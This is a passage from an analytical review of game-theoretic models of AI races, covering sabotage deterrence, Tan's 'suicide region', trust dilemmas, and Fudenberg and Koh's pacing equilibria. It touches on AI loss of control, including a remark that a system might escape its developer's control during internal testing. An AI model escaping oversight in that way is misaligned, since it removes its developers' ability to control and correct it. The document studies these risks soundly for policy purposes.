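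Governments that want to coerce each other over AI also have less dangerous ways to do it. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until the troops left, and they withdrew. Export controls on chips could work similarly if the United States offered to lift them in return for something specific, such as inspections. They would put pressure on China that it could end by complying, without creating a risk of catastrophe for both countries.

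The objection is therefore persuasive for most AI development, which continues whether or not it frightens anyone. It is weaker where a leader can credibly offer to stop. A country that began developing AI for the technology itself could still discover that its rivals would offer concessions if it slowed down, and might then speed up to win larger ones.

### Threatening the project instead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different kind of threat in 2025. They argued that major powers would sabotage any rival project that seemed close to giving one country control of superintelligence, and that the prospect of sabotage could deter such projects, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The threat is to destroy the rival's project, for example by a cyberattack on its data centres, so it doesn't depend on making AI more dangerous. In *AI Deterrence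 Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM relies on striking first, not on retaliating, and that it doesn't need a precise line that nobody may cross. They would use the heaviest sabotage against especially risky methods, such as letting AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement, which would encourage developers to choose safer ones. Critics at RAND had objected that a developer has little reason to stop if it would lose its programme either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that defending a project against sabotage would still be expensive and slow it down, and that gradually harsher attacks would show how far other countries were prepared to go.

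Mazarr, one of those critics, doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Delaney gives this kind of sabotage about a 25 per cent chance of delaying AI by at least six months. He thinks the United States might accept a slowdown if China also agreed to one, but that an attack on American soil could lead to a much wider war. In that case the two countries would be in an ordinary nuclear crisis over AI. The danger would be war, and either country could remove most of it by halting its AI project.

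## Does a larger shared catastrophe make rivals stop?

Even if nobody can use the danger of AI as a threat, fear of a catastrophe might still make rivals stop. In Powell's models, a side that expects a worse disaster tolerates less risk of it. But in the latest version (May 2026) of Tan's AI race model, rivals deploy AGI at the same point however bad the catastrophe would be.

Several other models imply that rivals will hold back if the potential catastrophe is bad enough. The models' results differ depending on what each side expects its rival to do and whether holding back makes anyone safer.

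### The suicide region

In Tan's model, two countries can each deploy AGI, and the race ends as soon as one of them does. That country, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe and creates a value V, of which the other country, the follower, receives a share S. With probability 1 − π the system is unsafe and each country loses D. The average payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

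follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country asks whether it would rather lead or follow. Leading is better once V passes the preemption threshold,

I/[(1 − 2S)π],

which does not contain D. A country that asked whether deploying was worth doing at all would compare the leader's payoff with zero. It would wait until V passed what Tan calls the survival threshold,

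[I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Suppose deployment costs 10, the follower gets nothing and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

| Loss to each country from a catastrophe (D) | Value above which leading beats following | Value above which the leader gains by deploying | Value above which the two countries gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

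The "suicide region" is the range of V between the preemption and survival thresholds. If V is 20 and D is 100, the leader expects 16 − 20 − 10, or −14, and the follower expects −20. Each country would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. When D rises to 1,000, countries still start deploying once V reaches 12.5, but the suicide region extends to a V of 262.5.

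In Tan's nuclear comparison, a country that waits survives and gets 0, so a first strike is worthwhile only when its value exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them. With the same numbers, that threshold is 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000. A worse war therefore makes a first strike less attractive, which is the usual argument for deterrence.

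He also doesn't expect warning disasters to make rivals stop. An AI system might cut power to hospitals while balancing an electricity grid, or help someone make a new pathogen. Such an event could persuade governments that a larger disaster would be worse than they had thought, but in the model a higher D doesn't delay deployment. It could also persuade them that AI is less likely to be safe, which would delay deployment a little. If their estimate of π fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. But with D at 100, the survival threshold would rise from 37.5 to 120, so rivals would be taking a much worse gamble when they deployed.

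### Making the leader pay or share

Tan accepts that a warning disaster could help if it led governments to change what rivals stand to gain or lose. One change he proposes is liability. Before deploying, a developer would hand over a deposit P, which it would lose if its system was unsafe. The follower pays no deposit, so P doesn't cancel, and the preemption threshold becomes

[I + (1 − π)P]/[(1 − 2S)π].

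In the example, a deposit of 50 doubles the threshold to 25. A deposit of twice D raises it to the level at which the two countries gain overall, which is 62.5 when D is 100.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the cost of human extinction, but he thinks the deposit would work best for smaller disasters and that even a partial deposit would help. No court could collect after human extinction, so he would make the developer forfeit the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. But his equation multiplies the deposit by the probability that the system is unsafe, as if the developer would lose it only in that case. If the developer were certain to lose it, a deposit of 40 would deter as much as 200 does in the equation. A developer could also keep its deposit by getting a certificate, so the remedy would be only as good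 as the tests behind the certificate. It is also hard to see who could make the American or Chinese government pay.

His other remedy is to give the follower a share of the winnings. When D is 100, a 40 per cent share raises the preemption threshold to 62.5. When D is 1,000, the share must be about 49 per cent to raise the threshold to the corresponding level of 512.5. With an equal split, nobody has a reason to be first. He suggests a windfall clause, an agreement made in advance to share the profits of AGI. A country that had won overwhelming power could break the agreement, which is the problem Patell and Guest found with promises of restraint.

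A bargain that delivers its benefits during the race would depend less on the winner's good faith. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that this pact can sometimes be self-enforcing.

Tan thinks inspections alone would not be enough. They would reassure a leader whose rival was years behind, but a rival that could see it was about to lose might rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine inspections with prize-sharing.

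### When both sides can wait

Comparing leading with following makes sense if somebody is about to deploy, but both countries could also wait. If V is 20 and D is 100, waiting together is worth 0, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20. If D is 1,000, the figures are 0, −194 and −200. Leading beats following by 6 in both cases, as Tan found, but the loss from leading instead of waiting together rises from 14 to 194.

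The decision therefore depends on how likely the rival is to deploy. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if this country waits. When D is 100, waiting is worth −20r, which is better than the −14 from deploying as long as r is below 70 per cent. When D is 1,000, waiting is better as long as r is below 97 per cent. With the larger catastrophe, each country has a reason to wait even if it thinks the other will very probably deploy.

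The contrast with nuclear weapons also looks weaker. Tan assumes that if a country holds back, its rival will also hold back in a nuclear standoff but will deploy in an AI race. If a government were sure that a nuclear attack was coming, though, waiting would not keep it safe. It would suffer much of the harm of war whether or not it waited so, as in the AI race, that harm would not affect its choice.

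Tan could reply that rivals can't go on waiting, for a reason found in the older economic work on preemption that he builds on. Suppose everyone knows that V will keep rising. With D at 100, the leader gains by deploying once V passes 37.5, so each country expects the other to deploy then. Just before that point, leading is worth about 0 and following is worth −20, so each would rather deploy slightly earlier. Expecting the other to do the same, each then wants to deploy earlier still, and this repeats until the value of V at which they deploy falls to 12.5.

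This argument holds only if deploying eventually becomes worthwhile. If V could never exceed 100 and D were 1,000, it never would, because the leader would need a V of 262.5. Each country could then wait and expect the other to keep waiting for the same reason. Better safety research could still make deploying worthwhile by raising π. Tan derives his thresholds from the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for future research, so his model doesn't show how long both countries could keep waiting.

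The catastrophe also stops cancelling if holding back gives the rival time to make its system safer, raising the chance of success from π to some higher figure π′. With S at 0, the preemption threshold then becomes

[I + (π′ − π)D]/π.

If holding back would raise the chance of a safe system from 80 to 85 per cent, the threshold is 18.75 when D is 100 and 75 when D is 1,000. Even a modest improvement in safety therefore makes the size of the catastrophe matter a great deal. If the rival would be more careless after winning, the effect reverses, and the prospect of a worse catastrophe speeds up deployment.

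### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and to race if the other races. A larger shared catastrophe can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

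Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the danger this creates. If only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

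(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 per cent, the left side equals 20. The table shows one country's average payoff for one cost below 20 and one above it.

| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c is 10 | Payoff if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 70 | 50 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |

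A large shared catastrophe makes mutual caution stable, but it never rules out a race. When the cost of catastrophe, c, is 10, accelerating is always better. When c is 30, a country does better to be careful if its rival is careful. But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 20 at either cost. The cost cancels, as it does in Tan's model, because the rival has already brought the catastrophe on both countries.

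Tan answers that this model describes countries choosing before a race begins, whereas in his model the rival is already accelerating. The distinction is fair, but a rival that is accelerating today may still be able to stop.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. In the example, if the second country to accelerate added more than 20 to the cost, each country would do better to be careful even if its rival accelerated.

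They also let the race run for many rounds, with countries earning money from less advanced AI until AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and each country sticks to the programme it chose at the start. When c is 10, mutual caution holds only if careful development earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. When c is 30, it can hold even if accelerating earns up to 1.1 more per round. If the newest models earn the most money, which seems likely, a small c won't be enough to sustain mutual caution. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly concludes that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

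*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simple case to calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a side to prefer holding back. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A side that builds alone gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. If its rival is holding back, it therefore prefers to do the same when the chance of losing control is above W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 per cent if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is ninety-nine times as bad. Schelling's game gave the same figure for the smallest threat that would make an opponent yield.

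The post points out that the dividing line doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race. But the worse losing is, the more the two sides must trust each other. Suppose the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back as long as it thinks its rival is less than about 56 per cent likely to build. If losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the limit falls to about 29 per cent.

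Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing undermines itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would overpower any military. But if it were that powerful, losing control of it would be disastrous, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished, and the few people in charge could overturn their own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that if American and Chinese leaders understood this, both would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

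In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A side should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. This is why they think a treaty could work without perfect inspections. But the result depends heavily on the value of cooperation. If both sides holding back were worth 3 instead of 10, each would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back.

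Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the United States would race despite the danger. Its leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and that if they don't build it, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. They regard Chinese domination as being as bad as extinction, so they build. But assuming a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the United States should hold back if its leaders think extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination, because there is an 80 per cent chance that China won't build at all.

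### When one side's caution lowers the risk

Many of these models build on one in which each team has some control over the danger, whatever the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams that each have a skill level and choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first advanced AI. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, another team's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams.

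If nobody knows how skilled any team is, and skill can lie anywhere from 0 to μ, each of n teams with enmity e chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if that figure is above 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 50 per cent safety and five teams choose 20 per cent. If enmity is halved, two teams choose complete safety.

Information about skill can make the race more dangerous. With μ at 2 and e at 1, two teams that know nothing about their skills take no risk. If each team knows only its own skill, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If each knows both teams' skills, it is about 42 per cent.

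Armstrong and colleagues fix the value of a disaster at 0, so they don't consider what happens if it gets worse, but their measure of enmity implies an answer. Enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, or (W − L)/(W + C), which is also the earlier formula for tolerable risk. In the standard example, where W is 100, L is 20 and C is 900, enmity is 0.08. If C rises to 1,900, enmity falls to 0.04.

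When skill matters little (μ = 0.1), two teams with an enmity of 0.08 run a 37.5 per cent chance of disaster, while two teams with an enmity of 0.04 run none. A worse disaster makes teams more careful because a team that cuts corners adds to the danger even when it would have won anyway. The 37.5 per cent risk is far above the 8 per cent the teams would tolerate, but neither can reduce it to that level alone, since the other may win with an unsafe system.

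### Four strategic worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* applies similar reasoning to two countries that choose between racing and pausing. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. In the equations, a country that pauses can still finish first, and its system is then certain to be safe. Racing makes a country more likely to finish first, but its system has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

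The paper's 15 per cent figure is a judgement informed by surveys of AI researchers, though no survey measured it directly. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome.

The choices fall into four patterns, which the paper calls worlds. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. A clear lead means one country would win 88 per cent of the time if both raced or both paused.

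| World | What the countries do | Values of C if they are level | Values of C if one has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | None |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | None | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In such a race defeat is worth 0, so a C of 8.9 means that a catastrophe is 8.9 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. Many people would consider human extinction much worse than that, and two governments that agreed should both pause. A government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 and should race.

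The harm from a catastrophe, C, affects the choice between racing and pausing here, because one country's pause lowers the danger even if the other races. When two evenly matched countries race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, it still has an 18 per cent chance of finishing first with a safe system, so the risk falls to about 12 per cent. Once C is high enough, that reduction outweighs the better chance of winning that comes from racing. If a country that paused had no chance of finishing first, pausing alone wouldn't lower the risk, and the country would have no reason to do it.

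The results are sensitive to the model's other assumptions. When the countries are level, the trust world lies between 1.6 and 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence moves those boundaries to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing no longer gives such a decisive advantage. Lowering racing's risk from 15 to 5 per cent instead moves them to 2.9 and 5.2. A mutual pause then needs a worse catastrophe to be stable, but a country would pause alone over a less severe one than it would at 15 per cent, because taking less risk in the model also means gaining less speed.

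The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. It cites expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments announced in 2023 and 2024. This evidence is weak because it shows that people think a catastrophe would be bad, but not that governments think it would be several times worse than defeat. Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, who co-wrote the paper, work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

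### Safer technology, faster deployment

If danger holds rivals back, reducing the danger may encourage them to go ahead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a risky technology over time. Each state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −e if it loses and −1 if there is a disaster.

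In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the two settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that would suit them both, what they deploy depends on the risk that the most powerful version carries each time a state tries it. Above about 20 per cent, neither deploys anything while the gap lasts, and they choose the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the leader deploys while the laggard holds back. Below about 17 per cent, both always use the most powerful version they have.

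Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make each attempt safer but lead the states to make more dangerous attempts, so the total chance of disaster could rise. Once both states would use the most powerful version anyway, further safety improvements only lower that chance. Stafford and colleagues find that rivals reach this point sooner when they are more hostile, because they need less encouragement to deploy.

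Hostility also affects whether a close race is more dangerous. A moderately hostile laggard waits until it catches up before cutting corners, so the risk grows as the gap closes. A very hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of winning cuts corners while it is behind, and the risk falls if it draws level.

Tan's model has a milder version of the same effect. If better research raises the chance of a safe system from 80 to 95 per cent, the preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to 10.5, so deployment comes slightly earlier. But with D at 100, the survival threshold falls from 37.5 to 15.8, which removes most of the suicide region.

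### Which assumptions produce restraint

A larger catastrophe can have opposite effects on two countries that hold different beliefs about their rival.

| What a country believes | Effect of a larger catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The rival will deploy anyway, and holding back won't make its system safer | None |
| The rival might hold back too, but holding back alone achieves nothing | Mutual restraint becomes stable, but so does a mutual race |
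| Holding back lowers the risk whatever the rival does | The country holds back once the catastrophe is bad enough |
| Holding back would let a more careless rival win | The country deploys sooner |

Tan's result depends on the belief in the first row. That belief is most realistic at the end of a race, when a rival has a finished system and could deploy it within days. Earlier, each government has time to learn what the other intends and change course, so the trust dilemma is probably a better description.

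A larger catastrophe can also affect the two sides differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leader can reduce the danger by stopping, so a larger catastrophe should restrain the leader first, as long as the leader doesn't expect the follower to overtake it.

A mistaken belief that a rival will deploy can have the same effect as a correct one. With V at 20 and D at 1,000, two countries would both wait if each thought the other had a 90 per cent chance of deploying. If each became certain that the other would deploy, both would try to deploy first, even though neither had wanted to.

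## When would rivals slow down without being forced?

Rivals who would both rather wait are more likely to avoid a race if they can watch each other and change course. The economists Fudenberg and Koh model two AI firms that can do this, speeding up, slowing down or stopping at any moment. They wrote in response to the 2026 proposals for pacing, which means advancing AI capability no faster than safety work can match. They ask when the firms would choose pacing without a government forcing them to.

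### A race against a moving line

Each firm picks a speed from zero (a complete stop) to one (full speed). Its capability is the total of its progress so far. Safety is measured on the same scale and advances at a steady speed below one, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the more capable firm is level with safety or behind it. Once that firm moves ahead of safety, both firms face some chance of disaster at every moment, and the chance either stays the same or grows as the gap widens. This is a state risk, so a leader that stops while ahead of safety remains in danger until safety catches up.

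A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's rises. Equal progress raises both firms' profits, so neither wants to stop advancing forever.

In symbols, firm i has capability Aᵢ, safety stands at X and moves at speed g, and the leader's distance beyond the line is D = max(A₁, A₂) − X. The hazard rate is zero when D is zero or less. Otherwise it is

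λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D),

where λ₀ is a possible jump at the line and φ is a curve that never falls and never gets steeper. Firm i's profit at each moment is exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α larger than β, and it discounts future profit at a rate r.

### What racing and pacing are worth

The arithmetic is easiest if the hazard is the same everywhere beyond the line. Suppose two level firms start exactly on the line and discount the future at 10 per cent a year. Their profits grow by 6 per cent a year if both race, and safety moves at half of full speed. If both pace, profits grow half as fast but nothing can go wrong. Measured in years of current profit, pacing is worth

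1/(0.10 − 0.5 × 0.06) = 14.3.

If both race for ever and the hazard is h a year, racing is worth

1/(0.10 − 0.06 + h).

That comes to 20 at a hazard of 1 per cent and 11.1 at 5 per cent. Racing and pacing have equal payoffs at a hazard of 3 per cent.

Below 3 per cent, the firms cannot sustain mutual pacing, because either one can do better by racing for ever, however its rival responds. Above 3 per cent, both firms prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, so both may keep racing.

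Fudenberg and Koh's model therefore has two cutoffs for the hazard. Pacing becomes possible at the lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), which in this example is the break-even point of 3 per cent. Above the upper one, (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm wants to abandon). The upper cutoff depends on how much a firm gains from its own progress, but not on how much it loses from its rival's. If a year of full-speed work raises a firm's profit by about 12 per cent and a year of its rival's work lowers it by about 6, the upper cutoff is 6 per cent.

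| Hazard per year beyond the line | Both pace | Both race | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Which pattern can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3 | 20 | 50 | Racing |
| 5% | 14.3 | 11.1 | 16.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 8% | 14.3 | 8.3 | 11.1 | Pacing |

At 5 per cent, a firm that breaks away gains if its rival does nothing and loses if its rival starts racing too, so pacing can last only if each firm expects the other to react. At 8 per cent, a firm loses money by breaking away even if its rival never reacts, so each has its own reason to pace.

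The 5 per cent case looks like the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. But each firm would still like to race while the other holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and refrains only because it expects the other to respond.

When the hazard grows with distance from the line, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race starting on the line equally valuable. The same two cutoffs then apply. Patience also matters in this case, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later years of the race, when the danger is greatest, and so has more reason to pace.

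In the model, two kinds of safety improvement have opposite effects on restraint. If researchers make the zone beyond the line less dangerous, cutting the hazard from 5 to 2 per cent, racing becomes worth 16.7 and pacing can no longer last. Firms that had been pacing safely would begin a race with an 18 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. For firms that were already racing, the ten-year risk would fall from 39 to 18 per cent. If researchers instead move the line faster, at 0.8 of full speed, firms that pace give up less speed, because they move only as fast as the line does. The cutoffs then fall to 1.2 and 2.4 per cent, and pacing can last even at a hazard of 2 per cent.

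Faster safety work doesn't always end the risk of a race, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Why the leader has to slow first

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The follower's racing is harmless during the wait, since only the leader's pause can limit the danger. The leader decides whether to wait, and it gives up its lead if it does.

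A leader's willingness to slow down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the leader is on the safety line, the hazard beyond it is 5 per cent, and the follower is one year of full-speed work behind. If the leader paces, the follower catches up in two years. The leader's profit stays flat in the meantime, because its rival's faster progress cancels the benefit of its own. If both firms then pace, the leader's decision to pace is worth 13.5 years of its current profit. If the follower instead keeps racing after it draws level, and the leader joins in, that decision is worth only 10.9 years of profit, compared with 11.1 for racing from the start.

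Whether the leader slows down also depends on the size of its lead. At a hazard of 5 per cent, the leader in this example would wait up to about 13 years for a follower to catch up. At 3.5 per cent it would wait only two and a half years, and it would race for ever if catching up would take longer. A policy that holds a rival back, such as a ban on selling it advanced chips, could therefore make the leader less willing to pause, even though people often defend a lead as a way to buy time for safety. But when the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader on the line will pace however far behind its rival is.

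Firms that wait too long to slow down may no longer find it worthwhile. If two equally advanced firms are already past the line and the hazard is 5 per cent, a pause leaves them facing that danger without any growth in profits. They will still stop if safety can catch up within about 3.6 years, but if it would take longer, they do better by racing on. Since safety advances at half their speed, each year of racing adds a year to the pause they would need. Three years into a race, both would stop if each expected the other to, but after four years neither would, although nothing about the technology or their preferences had changed.

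### Strategies that depend on the past

The three ranges of hazard come from Markov equilibria, in which a firm considers only the present position (its own capability, its rival's and the safety line) and ignores earlier events. Real firms can remember, punish a broken promise or repay a favour. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also study subgame-perfect equilibria, in which strategies may depend on everything that has happened, as long as each firm would still want to follow its strategy whatever happened before.

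When the hazard is low, firms won't pace permanently even if they can remember past moves, because each can always secure the higher value of racing for itself. Fudenberg and Koh also rule out arrangements such as taking turns to lead, and show that two firms starting level on the line must race for ever, but only if the firms care little enough about the distant future. The example doesn't meet that condition, which at a hazard of 1 per cent would require the firms to discount the future at more than 29 per cent a year.

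The probability of disaster by any given date is limited in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the proof, one firm pauses alone and lets its rival take the lead. The rival would lose its own profits in a disaster, so it has a reason to wait for safety or stay close to it, and its caution protects the firm that paused. Pausing therefore guarantees a firm a minimum payoff. A very dangerous race would give the firm less than that, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The result requires safety to move at more than half of full speed and firms to discount the future faster than their own progress can raise their profits.

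Two profit-seeking firms that remember each other's past choices could cooperate and still choose to run a risk that the public would reject. In the intermediate range, if a firm's own progress is profitable enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium that leaves both firms better off than pacing does. The firms take turns developing beyond the line, and each accepts some danger during the other's turn because its own will come later.

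### Is the prospect of a race a threat?

In the intermediate range, a grim trigger is enough to keep both firms pacing. Under this rule, each firm paces as long as the other does, and if either departs from the agreed path, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for hazards up to the upper cutoff, the rule can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to a mutual race.

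The rule resembles a threat of shared danger. If one firm breaks the agreed pace, the other races too, which creates a risk of disaster that neither controls. The firms avoid that risk by keeping to the pace. The threat is believable because racing is a firm's most profitable response once its rival has broken the agreement.

Retaliation adds no danger. When one firm breaks away, it becomes the leader, and its own progress sets the hazard at 5 per cent a year, whether its rival joins the race or keeps pacing. The rival's response hurts the leader only by taking business from it, which in the example cuts the value of breaking away from 16.7 to 11.1. The risk of disaster matters because it makes a mutual race worth less than pacing, but the retaliating firm cannot raise or lower that risk. Its threat is therefore closer to a price war that firms hold in reserve to keep each other from cheating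 than to a threat that leaves something to chance.

The answer changes if each project can cause a disaster on its own. Suppose each firm racing beyond the line creates a separate hazard of 5 per cent. When the second firm joins the race, the total hazard rises to 10 per cent, and the first firm gets only 7.1 years of profit from breaking away. Retaliation now works partly by making the world more dangerous for both firms, as Schelling had in mind. The threat to retaliate is still believable, but barely, because the second firm would get 7.1 years of profit by racing and 6.7 by continuing to hold back.

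Even then, the threat can't end a race that has already begun. Under a grim trigger, a firm that stops racing gains nothing, because its rival will keep racing forever regardless. A more forgiving rule would give the firm a reason to stop, but would also reduce the penalty for racing briefly.

### Progress behind closed doors

A firm can respond only to progress it knows about, and AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it. During the delay, the rival can't see the new model, and the model brings neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead that the rival can never close, because both firms are now moving at full speed.

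Pacing is impossible with any delay if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and it can last with any delay if the hazard is above the upper one. Between the cutoffs, it can last only if the delay is short enough. In the running example, their formula gives a maximum delay of about six months at a hazard of 3.1 per cent, two and a half years at 3.5 per cent and 14 years at 5 per cent. These limits are long because profits in the example change slowly. If discounting, profit growth and the hazard were all ten times as high, the limits would be a tenth as long, so two and a half years would become three months.

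Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR follow their research. A company would give up the chance to cheat in exchange for its rival's restraint. But the assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is doubtful. If a system could escape its developer's control during testing, the period when progress is hidden would be dangerous, as well as a temptation to cheat.

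*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs competing to reach advanced AI early. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance them all together. Each would then slow to the speed that maximised their joint profits. Gan notes that real releases come late, omit private research and also reach foreign rivals, so publication would achieve less in practice and might help competitors outside the agreement.

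Agreements between countries may also break down over time. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause lasts only if countries are deterred from advancing in secret, and the monitoring this requires can eventually cost one country more than it gains from cooperating. Voluntary restraint then ends, though cheaper monitoring and faster responses can postpone that point. By contrast, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can pace for ever because watching each other costs them nothing.

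### Rival governments

Root models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, the two countries choose once, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Later games add "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Only cumulative existential risk, which he adds in the last game, could lead the two countries to cooperate on preventing the spread of dangerous systems.

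Root agrees with Fudenberg and Koh that a growing shared danger can turn rivals towards restraint, but they disagree about repetition. Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain themselves in the intermediate range because they will meet again, whereas repeated play adds to the instability in Root's games. This is probably because a breakthrough weapon or a first strike can settle the contest there, so a country that might be defenceless next year can't count on punishing its rival then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind earns less but survives to compete unless disaster ends both firms.

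They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is plausible if each government expects AI to bring gradual economic advantages, but much less plausible if either expects that the other, by taking the lead, would gain the power to disarm it.

### More labs, and safety they have to pay for

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms, but several companies work at the frontier. If the danger depends on the most capable company, a leader that slows down needs every close rival to stop when it catches up, and the race resumes if even one keeps going.

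Gan's model has three labs, each of which adds separately to a shared risk. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research, and arriving sooner improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts, and they run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe on the way. At the speed that would maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 6 per cent.

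If one lab alone slows to that speed, its rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The total risk falls to 57 per cent, which achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last either. Each lab would gain by speeding up again, because it would keep all the benefit of arriving early and bear only a third of the danger it added.

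Gan's results look much worse for self-restraint than Fudenberg and Koh's, but the two models differ in more than the number of firms. Each of Gan's labs chooses one research share for the whole period, so it can't slow down on condition that others do or speed up when another lab cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, those responses keep firms pacing in the intermediate range. The gap between racing and cooperation also depends on invented inputs, since Gan sets the strength of the competition so that three labs will race at the speed the scenario describes. With the same settings, two labs would run a 53 per cent risk, and four or five would run an 81 per cent risk. Gan's results are therefore good evidence that one lab achieves little by slowing down alone, but weaker evidence that several labs could never sustain restraint together.

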